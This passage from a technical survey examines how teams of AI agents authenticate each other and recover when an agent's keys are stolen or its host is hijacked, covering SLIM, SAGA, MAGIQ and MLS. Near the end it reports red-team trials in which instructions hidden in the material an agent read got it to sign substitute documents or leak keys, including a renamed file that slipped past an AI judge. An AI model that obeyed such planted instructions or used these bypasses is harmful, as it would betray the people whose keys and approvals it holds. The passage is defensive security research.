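A SLIM name has four parts: organisation, namespace, service and identifier. The operator chooses the first three, and the software derives the fourth from the agent's authenticated identity, which may be a did:key name. D's name might be acme/release/coder followed by its identifier. A message addressed to acme/release/coder alone can go to any instance of that service. If a clone has D's identity, it also gets the same identifier, so the full name doesn't distinguish the clone from D.

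The release team would use two group channels, one for data and one for control messages. SLIM derives each channel's identifier from the channel's name and the identity of its moderator, the participant who may invite and remove members. A is the obvious choice for moderator. But when an agent calls several services at once, SLIM creates a group on the first call and automatically makes the calling agent its moderator. If D makes such a call, the attacker on D's host can decide who belongs to that group.

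Muscariello and colleagues make both MLS and identity binding optional. The name identifier only tells the network where to send a message and doesn't prove an identity. When an operator turns identity binding on, E's software must verify D's identity and check that it matches the name D uses. The two settings protect against different things:

- With MLS alone, routing nodes can't read the team's messages, but SLIM doesn't require E to check that the member using D's name has D's identity.
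- With identity binding alone, E checks the name, but a routing node can read messages once it removes the encryption on its own connections.
- With neither, E relies on the network and on whatever checks the application adds.

An operator's statement that it uses SLIM therefore reveals little about who is in a session unless the operator also reports these settings. Chapman's profile leaves less to configuration because it requires agents to compare the keys.

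### SAGA: one-time keys and access tokens

Agents can also communicate without a shared group key. In *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), agents talk in pairs over TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and each side presents a certificate. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of owners and agents and enforces rules about which agent may contact which.

An owner first registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that the owner is human. The owner then signs a record for each agent with its name, device, network address and public keys. For E, the owner also deposits a batch of signed one-time public keys and a contact policy. The policy might allow 15 one-time keys for D and 10 for other agents from the same company. If several rules match, the most specific one applies.

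When D wants to send E a patch for the first time, the following happens:

1. D asks the Provider for access to E. The Provider checks E's policy, sends D the signed record and one of E's one-time keys, and reduces D's remaining allowance by one.
2. D checks the owner's signatures and opens a TLS connection to E. Each checks the other's certificate.
3. D sends E the one-time key and its own record, which the Provider has signed.
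4. D and E use Diffie–Hellman to compute a shared key. D combines its long-term secret access key with E's public one-time key, while E combines the matching one-time secret with D's public access key.
5. E creates an access token containing a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests and D's public access key. It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it to D.

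D attaches the token to each later request. E checks that it issued the token to D, that the token is still valid and that D has requests left. The Provider takes no further part until D needs another token.

This arrangement lets E control who contacts it but doesn't give the team a shared membership list. Each agent's owner decides separately who may contact it, so the lists for E and F may differ without either agent noticing. Letting all eight agents contact each other requires maintaining 56 permissions, one in each direction for each of the 28 pairs.

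#### What a compromised or copied agent can do

Syros and colleagues expect an attacker who takes over D to reach every agent that D may contact and to use every token D already has. SAGA limits the duration and volume of the abuse. With an allowance of 15 one-time keys and 10 requests per token, D can send E at most 150 requests before E's owner has to raise the allowance. A malicious patch needs only one request, so a cap helps more against flooding or slow data theft than against a single well-chosen attack.

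The Provider won't register a copy that D makes of itself, because only owners can register agents. The copy can still act with D's keys and tokens. E counts requests against each token, so D and its copy share one quota. The signed record of D's device and address doesn't expose the copy, because the protocol never has E compare that record with the machine D is actually using.

The researchers tested eight attacks by a malicious agent. SAGA blocked seven of them:

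- contacting an agent without a valid certificate
- contacting it without a one-time key or token
- using a token that had expired or run out of requests
- presenting another agent's signed record
- using a token issued to another agent
- contacting an agent whose policy forbids it
- registering copies without a human owner

The eighth test is the closest to a compromised D. The attacker had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token expired. The test with another agent's token assumed that the thief lacked that agent's keys, but an attacker on D's host can take both the token and the keys.

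The slides for the NDSS security conference talk *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) report formal proofs, made with the tools Verifpal and ProVerif, of authentication during registration, authentication between agents, and secrecy of their messages against an attacker who controls the network. The slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. The original paper also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the secret keys, so its guarantees for D's identity no longer apply once someone copies D's keys.

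#### Overheads and the trade-off in token size

The cryptography for each new token took about 7 milliseconds. In the tests, agents scheduled a meeting, compiled an expense report and wrote a blog post, with the two agents and the Provider on different continents. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks in which the models alone took from 27 seconds to 6 minutes. For m requests and a limit of Q requests per token, Syros and colleagues model the total overhead as:

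```
overhead = (round trip to Provider + cryptography) × m/Q, rounded up
```

D needs ten tokens for 100 requests if Q is 10, but only two if Q is 50. With the larger limit, D contacts the Provider eight fewer times, but a thief can send up to 50 requests with one stolen token.

#### A dishonest Provider

SAGA depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) demonstrates attacks by a compromised Provider. It could register users without confirming that they were human, which leaves nobody to hold responsible for their agents. It could also issue more one-time keys than a policy allows. Most seriously for the release team, it could discard an order from D's owner to deactivate D and still send the owner a confirmation.

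The owners' signatures normally stop the Provider from inventing keys for their agents. But in the implementation that Syros and colleagues tested, the certificate authority ran as part of the Provider. An attacker who controlled both could probably certify a false owner key and sign any record.

Laws and colleagues compare several remedies. In the strongest, a group of servers must agree on every operation, which prevents a minority of compromised servers from breaking the rules but cuts throughput to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the throughput, and sending test requests from auditing agents keeps about 85%. These two methods detect misconduct after it has begun, so D could keep working for a while after its owner ordered it to stop.

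### MAGIQ: post-quantum sessions with message budgets

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAGA's Provider and owner-signed agents but replaces the cryptography with post-quantum methods. It also lets D's owner limit which agents D may contact, the number of sessions, the number of messages in each session and how long D may stay active. In SAGA, only the receiving side sets limits.

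MAGIQ enforces the message limit with a hash chain. Suppose D's owner allows three messages to E. D picks a random-looking starting value s₀ and computes:

```
s₁ = Hash(s₀, 1, session, E)
s₂ = Hash(s₁, 2, session, E)
s₃ = Hash(s₂, 3, session, E)
```

The owner signs s₃ together with the number 3. D reveals s₂ with its first message, and E checks that hashing s₂ gives s₃. D reveals s₁ with the second message and s₀ with the third. D then has no values left and needs another signature from the owner to start a new chain. Every hashing step includes the session and E's name, so D can't reuse the values with F. E keeps a chain for its own replies.

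For work with several agents, A opens a separate session with each and divides a total budget among them. The owner combines the end values of all the chains into a single hash and approves the chains with one signature. A can then prove to each agent that its chain belongs to the approved set. As in SAGA, the agents don't share a membership list, and F can't learn from its own session whether E belongs to the same job.

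#### Attribution to a third party

D signs its opening message to E. For later messages, it computes an authentication code with a key that D and E share. This is enough to identify D to E, since E didn't write the message itself. Avizheh and colleagues also state that anyone can verify which agent sent a message, but this is hard to reconcile with the protocol's message format. After receiving a chain value from D, E could pair it with a different text and use the shared key to compute a valid code for that text. H would have stronger evidence if D signed each message, as it does in Chapman's profile.

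#### Proof and corrupted agents

The security proof uses universal composability. In this method, researchers describe an ideal system in which an incorruptible party enforces all the rules, then show that no observer could tell the real protocol from the ideal system, even with other protocols running at the same time. Avizheh and colleagues prove this for registration, authorisation, two-agent sessions and one-to-many sessions. The proof assumes secure TLS connections, a trustworthy certificate authority, a shared clock, unforgeable signatures and hash functions that behave like random functions. It also assumes that the Provider follows the protocol.

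The proof allows for corrupted agents that share their keys with clones and behave arbitrarily. An honest E can still enforce D's message limit, which fails only if both agents are corrupt. But the proof covers only static corruption, in which the attacker chooses the corrupted agents before the protocol starts. It doesn't cover the running example, in which the attacker takes over D during the session.

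The location of the owner's signing key matters as much, because an attacker who can get new chains signed can get around the message limit. Avizheh and colleagues assume that trusted hardware protects the owner's software, and in their experiments the owner and the agents shared one device. The release team would be safer if the owner signed on a separate machine, with a limit on how many chains could be signed there.

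Cloning creates another problem for MAGIQ. Agents sign with XMSS, a post-quantum scheme in which each signature uses up a one-time key, so the signer must track which keys it has used. If the operator restores D from a snapshot or runs two copies, even for a harmless reason, the original and the copy may sign different messages with the same key. Someone who sees both signatures may then be able to forge a third.

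#### Measured costs

Creating the XMSS keys took about 36 seconds for an owner and another 36 for each agent, but this is done only once. Each cryptographic step in opening a session took less than 5 milliseconds. In two-agent tasks, MAGIQ added 0.176 seconds and SAGA added 0.165, while the models took between 7 and 36 seconds. Opening a session in MAGIQ uses 88.65 kilobytes of network traffic, about 42 times as much as in SAGA, mainly because post-quantum certificates and signatures are large. To open sessions with the other seven agents, A would need about 620 kilobytes of traffic and, at the measured rate, 57 milliseconds of computation. Those amounts are small for a software release, but they could add up for agents that open many short sessions.

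### Comparison of the bindings

In the table, "at issue" means the platform checks the property when it grants a credential. "Declared" means the owner has signed a description of the host, but other agents don't check it. "No" means the design doesn't bind the property.

| Design | Key | Owner | Name | Task | Tools | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did:key alone | Yes | No | The key is the name | No | No | No |
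| Workload identity (SPIFFE, AIMS) | Yes | Organisation only | Yes | No | At issue, if the check includes their files | At issue |
| A2A profile for MLS | Yes, for membership and statements | No | The key is the name | Declared purpose of each message | No | No |
| SLIM with MLS and identity binding | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SLIM with neither | No | No | Routing label only | No | No | No |
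| SAGA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits on requests and time only | No | Declared |
| MAGIQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits on messages and time only | No | Declared |

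## When does a session recover after an agent's keys are stolen?

Suppose an attacker copies D's keys once and then leaves D's host. D's software, tools and weights are unchanged, and D can generate new keys at any time. Post-compromise security means that messages become secure again after such a theft, under certain conditions. The key update that restores security is called healing, and its success depends mostly on whether the thief has D's signature key and uses it.

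### Temporary use of a key and theft of the key

Cryptographers first defined post-compromise security in 2016, in a weak and a full form. In the weak form, the attacker has access to the victim's long-term secrets only during the compromise, while in the full form the attacker learns those secrets and keeps them (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024, *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems*). D's main long-term secret is its private signature key.

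The weak form applies to an agent whose signature key sits in hardware that signs on request but never releases the key. An attacker on D's host can request signatures only until it loses access. After that, D and E can safely start a new session even if neither has stored anything from earlier ones. Each only has to sign something new, such as a random number chosen by the other.

The attacker could have used D's hardware to sign a batch of KeyPackages in advance, each containing the attacker's own encryption keys. If A later invited D with one of these, the attacker could read the new session but not sign messages in it. Applications that use MLS have to set a maximum lifetime for KeyPackages, and a short one limits this attack.

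Full theft is harder to recover from. If D needs only its signature key to start a session, a thief with a copy can do everything D can, and E can't tell the two apart. D needs another secret that the thief lacks and E can check. A protocol can provide this by storing a secret, mixing fresh random values into it as the agents communicate, and requiring the latest version for the next step. A thief who misses one update can't compute the later versions. MLS works this way from one epoch to the next.

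### A theft in epoch 10

In epoch 10 the attacker copies D's entire state and leaves. The copy contains the epoch's secrets, D's signature key, and D's private keys in the key tree. It doesn't contain keys that D has already deleted, so earlier messages stay secret. From then on, the attacker records all traffic but sends nothing.

The thief can read messages from all eight agents for the rest of epoch 10. As Beurdouche and colleagues explain, stealing a single message key would have exposed only one message, and stealing the secret that generates D's chain of message keys would have exposed only D's later messages in the same epoch.

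A then refreshes its own keys with a commit that starts epoch 11. D needs the new secret too, so A encrypts one copy to the public key of CD. The thief has the matching private key, decrypts that copy and computes all the keys of epoch 11. A commit by C would replace the keys of CD, but C would have to encrypt the new secret to D's leaf key, which the thief also has. The other seven agents can't shut the thief out by refreshing their own keys, however often they do it, unless they remove D.

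The session recovers when D makes its own commit, which starts epoch 12, because that commit replaces all of D's keys and encrypts nothing to the old ones.

| Epoch | What happens | Can the thief read new messages? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The attacker copies D's state | Yes, from the theft onward |
| 11 | A commits new keys for itself | Yes, using the private key of CD |
| 12 | D commits new keys for itself | No, because the thief can't decrypt any of D's ciphertexts |
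| 13 | Any agent commits | No, because D's old keys no longer open anything |

D's new keys must be unpredictable to the thief. A full copy of D's memory may include the state of its random number generator, which the thief could use to compute the new keys, so D has to mix in randomness collected after the theft. The other agents also have to process D's commit. If E sends a message in epoch 11 because the commit hasn't reached it yet, the thief can read that message.

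D's operator may never learn of the theft, so D should update its keys on a schedule. If it updates them every hour, a passive thief who copies its state at a random moment can read messages for about half an hour on average. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend requiring updates even from members that send nothing, and evicting members that stay idle too long.

In some sessions only A can issue commits, so D has to send an Update proposal with a new leaf key and wait for A to commit it. The session also recovers this way, because A encrypts the next secret to D's new key. Chapman's A2A profile allows this restriction but sets no rules for key updates, so an operator who adopts the profile has to arrange the updates separately.

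### What happens if the thief commits first

The thief can also send a commit as D. While the session is still in epoch 10, the thief creates a commit with a new leaf key for D and signs it with D's stolen signature key. The other seven agents check the signature, accept the commit as an ordinary key update by D, and move to epoch 11.

This time the real D loses access. The commit contains no ciphertext for D's leaf, because a committer doesn't need to send the secret to itself. D therefore stays in epoch 10 and can't read anything the others send in epoch 11.

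If the commit reaches D, D receives a validly signed commit in its own name that it never made. That is strong evidence of theft, provided D's harness records D's commits and reports the mismatch. If the thief or a dishonest delivery service withholds the commit from D, D only receives messages from an epoch it doesn't know. The same thing would happen if D had missed a commit because of a network fault.

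Rejoining the session, the usual response to such a fault, may restart the contest between D and the thief. If the session accepts external commits, D can use its signature key to rejoin and remove the thief, and the thief can then do the same to D. The other agents see D rejoin repeatedly, as it might on an unreliable machine, and can't tell which copy is genuine.

If D and the thief both issue a commit in epoch 10, the order of delivery determines which of them stays in the session. D may not know about the thief. A thief who has the session's secrets but not D's signature key can't take D's place this way, because the other members reject a commit without D's signature.

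### Replacing the signature key

After D's commit in epoch 12, the thief still has D's old signature key. The key alone is of little use for sending messages in that session, because messages also need the session's encryption keys. But if the thief gets those from another compromised member, they can send messages that appear to come from D. Even without the encryption keys, the thief can publish KeyPackages in D's name, start new sessions as D, and rejoin the old session if it accepts external commits.

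To end this, D generates a new signature key, asks the issuer to certify it, and puts the new key and credential into its leaf with another commit. The others check this commit with D's old signature key, the only one they have for D, so the thief could make the same change first. Beurdouche and colleagues warn that an attacker who follows the protocol can request a new credential for the compromised member and may obtain the new private key. An issuer that accepts the old key as sufficient proof can't tell D's request from the thief's.

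The issuer also has to invalidate the old credential, and every other agent has to check whether it has been invalidated, or the agents may disagree about which commits to accept. A short-lived certificate limits the damage because it soon expires. With a did:key name, the agents have to stop accepting D's old name.

Recovery is simpler when D's signature key is stored in hardware. If the attacker could only request signatures and has left the host, D's next honest commit restores both secrecy and authentication in that session, and D can keep its credential. The session's encryption keys are harder to protect in hardware because many of them change with every message. Beurdouche and colleagues still recommend storing the longer-lived private encryption keys as carefully as the signature key, because an attacker who has them can open the commits and compute everything else.

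### Healing when an agent belongs to several sessions

Suppose D belongs to two sessions besides the release session: one with E alone for review comments, and another with an outside agent, X, that maintains a software library. *The Complexities of Healing in Secure Group Messaging*, by Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok, examines what one key update achieves in this situation. It compares groups built from pairwise channels, as in the Signal messenger's original group design, with groups that have their own shared keys, as in MLS.

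With pairwise channels, D and E use one channel for their messages in every group they share. When D sends an update to the release team, it renews its channels with all seven agents, which heals any other group made up only of those agents. In MLS, each session has separate keys, so the same update heals only the release session.

| After D updates only in the release session, can the thief ... | Pairwise channels | MLS |
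|---|---|---|
| read new messages to D in the release session? | No | No |
| read new messages in D's session with E? | No | Yes |
| read new messages in D's session with X? | Yes | Yes |
| pose as D to E in a new session? | No | Yes |

D could update every session it belongs to, but the thief could still use the old signature key to start a new one. For example, the thief could create a new identity, Y, and start a session with E, acting as both Y and D. Cremers and colleagues conclude that if attackers can create new users, MLS never fully restores authentication. They studied draft 11 of the protocol, but the limitation remains in the final standard. Beurdouche and colleagues state that members have to update each session separately and that these updates don't protect future sessions.

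#### Which keys to replace first

An agent can reduce this work by using one signature key in every session and having all its peers accept a replacement at once. A single update then restores authentication in all current and future sessions. The agent still has to replace its encryption keys in each session, or the thief can keep reading messages.

Cremers and colleagues prefer that D replace its signature key first. The thief can then read D's sessions a little longer but can no longer forge D's updates, so the other agents know that the next encryption key comes from D. If D replaces a session's encryption key first, the thief can't read that session but can still act as D, and may undo the repair. The operator usually doesn't know when a theft happened, so can't choose the order afterwards. But if D replaces its signature key more often than its encryption keys, a signature update is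 more likely to be the first one after a theft.

The timing of updates can also reveal information. If D updates all its sessions after every hundred messages it sends anywhere, X can tell from frequent updates that D is busy in other sessions. Updating at fixed times avoids this.

Cremers and colleagues propose ratcheting signatures to replace signature keys across sessions. D regularly generates a new key pair and sends an update message, from which E obtains the new public key. They build the scheme from an ordinary signature algorithm and prove that a stolen key becomes useless once E has accepted a genuine update that D made after the theft. The proof doesn't cover the case where the thief gets E to accept a false update first.

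MLS itself can carry some healing from one session to another. After D's update, D and E can derive a secret from the release session's new keys and use it as a pre-shared key in their own session. The thief doesn't have that secret, so it can't compute that session's next keys. This works well when both sessions have the same members or one's members are a subset of the other's. For D's session with X, someone would first have to send X the secret over a channel the thief can't read.

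### Why tolerance of lost state prevents full recovery

All these methods assume that D still has its latest keys. A program can lose its keys if it crashes, has a memory error, or is restored from an old backup. Cremers, Medinger and Naska examined whether a system can let a user who has lost keys back in and still keep out someone who stole them. Their formal results concern conversations between two parties, each with one device.

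They divide what a party stores into two parts. The static state is its fixed identity, typically a long-term key pair. The dynamic state is the set of secrets that change as messages pass. A conversation is the whole exchange between the two parties, which may run over several sessions. The theorem uses two definitions, here applied to D and E:

- A protocol is resilient if, after every loss of dynamic or static state, an honest party can continue to send and receive messages.
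- A conversation has full post-compromise security if, once D has healed in one session, the attacker can't learn the secrets that D uses with E in any session. The only exceptions are a new compromise of D or a compromise of E.

The theorem is that no resilient protocol provides full post-compromise security for the conversation. If D loses its dynamic state, it still shares only its identity with E, so a resilient protocol must let D start a new session from its static state alone. A thief who copied that static state can do the same, even after D has healed every existing session. If D loses its static state too, it recovers the same identity from a backup or another service, so the thief's copy still works.

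Signal's protocol, for example, recovers within a session, but the app keeps up to 40 sessions for a pair of devices and shows the messages from all of them as one conversation. An attacker with a user's long-term secrets can start a new session after the old ones have recovered, and the other user sees the attacker's messages in the same chat. Signal allows new sessions so that people who lose their session state can keep talking.

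The theorem still applies if D regularly replaces its long-term key. D then needs another secret, such as an account password, to authorise a new key after losing the old one, and that secret becomes the static state.

#### The formal models

Cremers and colleagues checked the argument with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model for attacks and can sometimes prove that there are none. They began with a model in which two parties share one session and never lose their state. When they added state loss, Tamarin proved that a party without a means of recovery can't continue. When they added recovery, the parties could continue, but Tamarin found attacks on full post-compromise security.

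Several rules for managing sessions have also been tried. One lets only the newest session send messages, which stops an attacker from using an old session but not from starting a newer one with the stolen identity. Another passes a secret token from each session to the next and requires it to start a new session. This locks out a thief who didn't capture the token, but it also locks out an honest party who loses it. A trusted third party could store the token instead, but it would have to release the token to anyone who proves the right identity, including the thief.

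| Rule for sessions | Can an honest party recover from lost session state? | Full post-compromise security? |
|---|---|---|
| One session, no recovery | No | Yes |
| Any number of sessions | Yes | No |
| Only the newest session sends | Yes | No |
| Each session passes a token to the next | No | Designed to provide it |
| A third party stores the token | Yes | No |

Tamarin found the attack on the model with any number of sessions automatically, in about six minutes. It needed some guidance to find the attack on the rule that only the newest session sends. For the third-party rule, the researchers specified the attack themselves and built it step by step in the tool. These results show that attacks exist in three particular models, which represent sessions abstractly and omit the details of encryption. The claim about all resilient protocols depends on the more general argument that recovery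 must start from something the thief also has. To avoid this problem, a designer would have to give the honest party something that survives the loss of state and that the thief couldn't copy.

#### A better rule for old sessions

A system can still recover if the thief gets only the dynamic state. Cremers and colleagues propose three changes to the way current messengers manage sessions:

1. Only the newest session may send messages.
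2. Each device keeps two sessions, and uses the older one only to receive messages that were already on their way.
3. The app shows a late message at the point in the conversation where its session was active, and highlights it.

Tamarin proved that, under this policy, the whole conversation recovers after dynamic state is stolen. The proof took about an hour on a laptop. Tamarin also confirmed that a party stops accepting messages from a session once two newer ones have replaced it. When the two-session limit was removed, Tamarin found an attack in which the thief injects messages through one of these old sessions.

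Keeping only one session would be safer but less practical. If D and E each started a session at the same moment, each might delete its own in favour of the other's, and neither could then decrypt the next message. Keeping many sessions avoids repeated requests to resend messages but gives a thief more old sessions to exploit. Signal set its limit of 40 sessions when the app started a new one every hour, so the limit covered about 40 hours of delayed messages. The app no longer starts sessions hourly, but it still has the same limit.

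### Agents restored from snapshots

The formal models include neither groups nor AI agents, so applying the theorem to a team of agents is an inference. Cremers and colleagues extend it to groups only in a remark. They point out that an MLS member can rejoin with its static state after losing its session keys, and that a thief with the same static state could rejoin in the member's place.

The definitions fit agents closely. D's signature key and credential are its static state, and its current session keys are its dynamic state. When an operator restores D from last night's snapshot, D's session keys go back to last night's epoch. Cremers and colleagues use a restored backup as an example of dynamic state loss. Operators can restart agents automatically and often, so a session that locked D out after every restart would be hard to use.

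Restarts also make theft harder to detect. A detector might compare message counters or a hash of the conversation, since a clone's values would soon differ from the original's. But D's values also differ from the session's after a restore, so the detector would raise false alarms, and an operator who learns to ignore them may ignore a real one.

#### Restart rules in SLIM

SLIM lets an agent that has gone offline return to its group without a new invitation, according to *Groups*, documentation from AGNTCY, the project that develops SLIM. The agent stays on the membership list, but the others leave it out of key updates while it is offline. When it returns, it announces that it is online, and the group makes new keys that include it. If an agent crashes, the others mark it as offline after it misses several heartbeats, short messages that each agent sends at regular intervals. They include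 it again automatically when it next sends a message or a heartbeat.

By default, SLIM keeps session keys in memory and loses them when the program stops. An operator can save them to an encrypted database instead. In AGNTCY's *Tutorial*, an application with this option restarts and resumes its session without repeating the invitation or the MLS key exchange. The database's encryption key comes from the agent's identity material, so a thief who copies that material and the database can probably read the session keys.

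SLIM automatically updates a returning agent whose keys belong to an old epoch. The documentation doesn't specify what the agent must prove first. If its identity key is enough, SLIM is resilient in the sense of the theorem, but a thief with D's key could take D's place while D is offline. If the agent must prove that it has the current session keys, a healed session would keep the thief out. But under the default settings, D would lose those keys in a crash and couldn't return.

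#### Restart rules in the A2A profile

Chapman's A2A profile is stricter about damaged snapshots. If D's saved session is corrupt or incomplete, D must discard it and set up the session again rather than continue with only part of the keys. This rule doesn't cover a snapshot that is complete but old. D could load such a snapshot successfully and then fail to read any messages from the current epoch.

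Setting up the session again depends on the key in D's did:key name. A session between only D and E closely matches the theorem's two-party setting. The thief contacts E, authenticates with D's stolen key and starts a new session. E's checks succeed because the name and the key match. E has no reason to suspect the new session, since agents following the profile also start a new session to recover from failures.

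The profile also lets operators protect saved session keys with the same measures they use for the private identity key, such as file permissions on one directory. A thief who can read that directory would then get both static and dynamic state. If D's identity key were in hardware that doesn't release it, the thief would get only the session keys, and D could recover with an ordinary update.

#### Proof of earlier membership

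Applications using MLS can also require a returning agent to present a pre-shared key that it exported from its earlier session state. In the timeline above, the thief has D's keys from epoch 10 and could read epoch 11, so a pre-shared key from either epoch would admit the thief as well as D. A key from epoch 12 or later would admit only D.

But if the operator restores D from a snapshot made in epoch 10, D doesn't have the later key either. The session then has to reject both D and the thief, or accept evidence from D that the thief also has. The operator can make this less likely by saving D's session state after every commit and deleting the older copies. The other agents need the pre-shared key too, including any that joined after D exported it.

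When D has lost its recent keys, a person or system has to confirm its identity through a channel that doesn't rely on the stolen key. A team that restarts agents many times a day would probably want to automate this, and a workload identity platform could do it. The platform would reject a thief on another machine, but not an attacker who got back onto D's host.

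## What can be guaranteed while the attacker still controls the host?

D could recover from a stolen key because the attacker had left. Now suppose the attacker stays on D's host, reads its memory, sees each new key as D creates it and decides what the machine sends. The other agents would like a test that D passes and the attacker fails. No cryptographic test can do this if three premises hold:

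1. Everything D can use to prove its identity is on the host or passes through it.
2. The attacker can copy all of it, including new keys.
3. D's host can act alone, with no other machine having to agree.

Suppose E sends D a random challenge. Whatever the protocol, D computes its reply from three inputs:

```
reply = f(D's secrets, E's challenge, fresh random values)
```

The attacker has D's secrets, sees the challenge and can draw random values too, so it can compute f exactly as D would, and each possible reply is equally likely from either. Any test therefore accepts the attacker with the same probability as it accepts D. Adding more rounds doesn't help, because the attacker also has D's record of the earlier rounds.

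The argument only concerns who sent a message, so E can still check a patch by running the tests itself. The attacker can't sign as E or read old messages whose keys D has deleted, and A can still remove D from the session. E might also notice D behaving oddly, but the attacker could leave D's model running as usual and change one line of D's patch.

### New keys on the same host

An attacker on the host can read the random secret behind each of D's key updates and derive the same new keys, so even updating every minute would not restore security. Replacing D's signature key on that host fails for the same reason.

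Older work on recovery also relies on the attacker leaving. In *Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults*, Canetti and Herzberg consider machines that an attacker infects temporarily, and note that such a machine seems to need fresh randomness to become secure again. In *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-ins*, Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (1998) let attackers return repeatedly and even change a victim's keys, but each break-in is temporary, and the victim regains authenticated communication with help from others. An attacker who is still present also reads the fresh randomness, so the operator has to end the attacker's control, for example by rebuilding the host, before new keys are useful.

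While the attacker controls the host, a defence has to make one of the premises false. It can keep a secret off the host, prevent the attacker from copying a secret, or require confirmation from a second machine.

### Keys that the attacker can use but not copy

If D's signature key is in a security chip that never releases it, the attacker can request signatures only while on D's host. This makes weak post-compromise security possible once the attacker leaves.

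While the attacker is present, the chip helps much less. It can't distinguish the attacker's requests from those made by D's harness. The session's encryption keys are usually in ordinary memory, so the attacker can also read everything the team sends to D.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, call this a confused-deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets an authorized program to act for them. They tested three AI models on signing tasks, with hostile instructions hidden in the material the models read. When the hidden instruction was to sign the wrong document, the comparison system already kept its key in a keystore but made no further checks. When the instruction was to steal the key, it kept the key in an ordinary file.

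| Attacker's goal | Trials | Success in the comparison system | Success with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a substitute document signed | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Get another document signed before the main task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |

The result in the last row comes from moving the key into a keystore, which left the agent no key file to read. This didn't prevent the misuse in the first two rows. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials against the comparison systems and in none against the full system. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model that followed the hidden instructions in only 1 of 48 unprotected trials.

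These trials used a software emulation of a keystore. The researchers also measured a real security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which took about 341 milliseconds per signature. A complete request took 1.3 seconds on average with one agent signing, and 31 seconds with 20 agents sharing the chip. In the 20-agent case, 67 of 100 requests failed because the agents' sessions expired or ran out of quota. MLS members sign every message, so a busy team sharing one TPM would soon have to wait for signatures. Sambrook and Sovio intend their system for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on code and release files.

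### A signer that checks each request

A separate program can hold the key, or control access to the chip, and refuse requests that break a policy. The attacker can then get only the signatures that the policy allows, provided they can't bypass the program. Three recent designs work this way, but their threat models all exclude an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel on an ordinary machine.

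#### Approving the exact content in advance

Sambrook and Sovio's strictest check compares hashes. Suppose D's operator has reviewed a patch and wants D only to apply it and sign the result. Before D reads anything from outside, the operator registers the patch's hash with the signer. If D later requests a signature on different content, the hashes don't match and the signer refuses in less than a millisecond. The signer also limits which tools an agent may call and how many signatures it may request, up to 15 per session in the tests.

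This check can't cover D's usual work, because nobody knows the hash of a patch that D hasn't written yet. For such requests, another AI model first judges whether the signature fits the user's original instruction. This judge is given details such as the file's name and size, but not its contents. It blocked every attempt to substitute appendix_b.txt for the contract.txt the user had named, but none of 60 attempts when the substitute was named contract_v2_final_approved.txt. The attack succeeded in 80.0% of trials with one model and 66.7% with another, about the same as without the judge.

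The system therefore also asks a person to approve any signature without a registered hash. With this rule on, no attack succeeded in 60 trials with two models. But the requests were blocked when they timed out, so the trials show that the signer waits for an answer but don't test whether people recognise a bad request. Someone who has to approve every commit D makes may stop reading them carefully.

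Sambrook and Sovio treat the agent as untrusted, but they don't model a compromised operating-system kernel or discuss administrator control separately. They warn against making the same key available to Git through the standard connection to the chip, because an agent that can run shell commands could then get signatures without passing any of the checks. An attacker with kernel control could probably create the same bypass.

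#### Approval from another device

*Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) adapts for agents the passkeys that people use in place of passwords, which are keys held in hardware. A background program separate from the agent uses secure hardware to store a different key for each outside service. The agent's harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked model can't request a signature for one site and use it at another. Each signature also covers a counter and a fresh challenge from the service, which prevents the attacker from collecting signatures now to use later.

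A person signs a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when the permission expires, and which actions need separate approval. For those that need approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device, such as a phone. The person approves with a passkey, and the service checks the approval. The passkey isn't on D's host, so it's no longer true that the host has every necessary secret. If publishing requires this approval, the attacker can't publish with D's keys alone.

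The design covers malicious code that runs on the agent's machine with the same user's privileges. The authenticator refuses requests from processes it didn't launch, although this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably establish where a process came from. For agents in the cloud, the design also covers an attacker who controls the sandbox's software image but not the hardware beneath it. It releases keys only after remote attestation shows that the sandbox is running the expected software. The design doesn't cover an attacker with administrator or kernel control of a developer's machine, and Santhanalakshmi Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator can defeat the process check.

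An attacker who controls D's host could also subvert the approval step. The program on that host writes the summary that the person reads, but the passkey signs a hash of the request. The attacker could show a summary of a harmless action and send the hash of a harmful one, unless the phone computes the hash from what it displays.

The authenticator logs every request it signs or refuses, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Services also receive the latest hash. An administrator could stop the logging, but this would leave a detectable gap. Nobody has built the full system yet, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how carefully people review requests.

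#### A local service that holds the key

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, put the agent's private key in a local service that also controls the agent's access to models, tools and stored data. They call the service the Agent Kernel, but it is separate from the operating system's kernel. The agent can ask for a signature but never receives the key. The service allows only actions that the developer, the operator and the current context all permit:

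```
allowed actions = developer's set ∩ operator's set ∩ context's set
```

If the developer allows D to read, write and publish but the operator allows only reading and writing, D can't publish. When D delegates work to another agent, it can pass on only permissions it already has.

Zou and colleagues include malicious tools in their threat model. Before a tool runs, the service has the operating system restrict which files and network addresses the tool and its child processes can use. This protection depends on the operating system, and a compromise of its kernel is out of scope. They also assume that the attacker can't extract the key from the service or reach models, tools and storage by another route. An administrator can often load code into the kernel, so an attacker with administrator control would usually break these assumptions.

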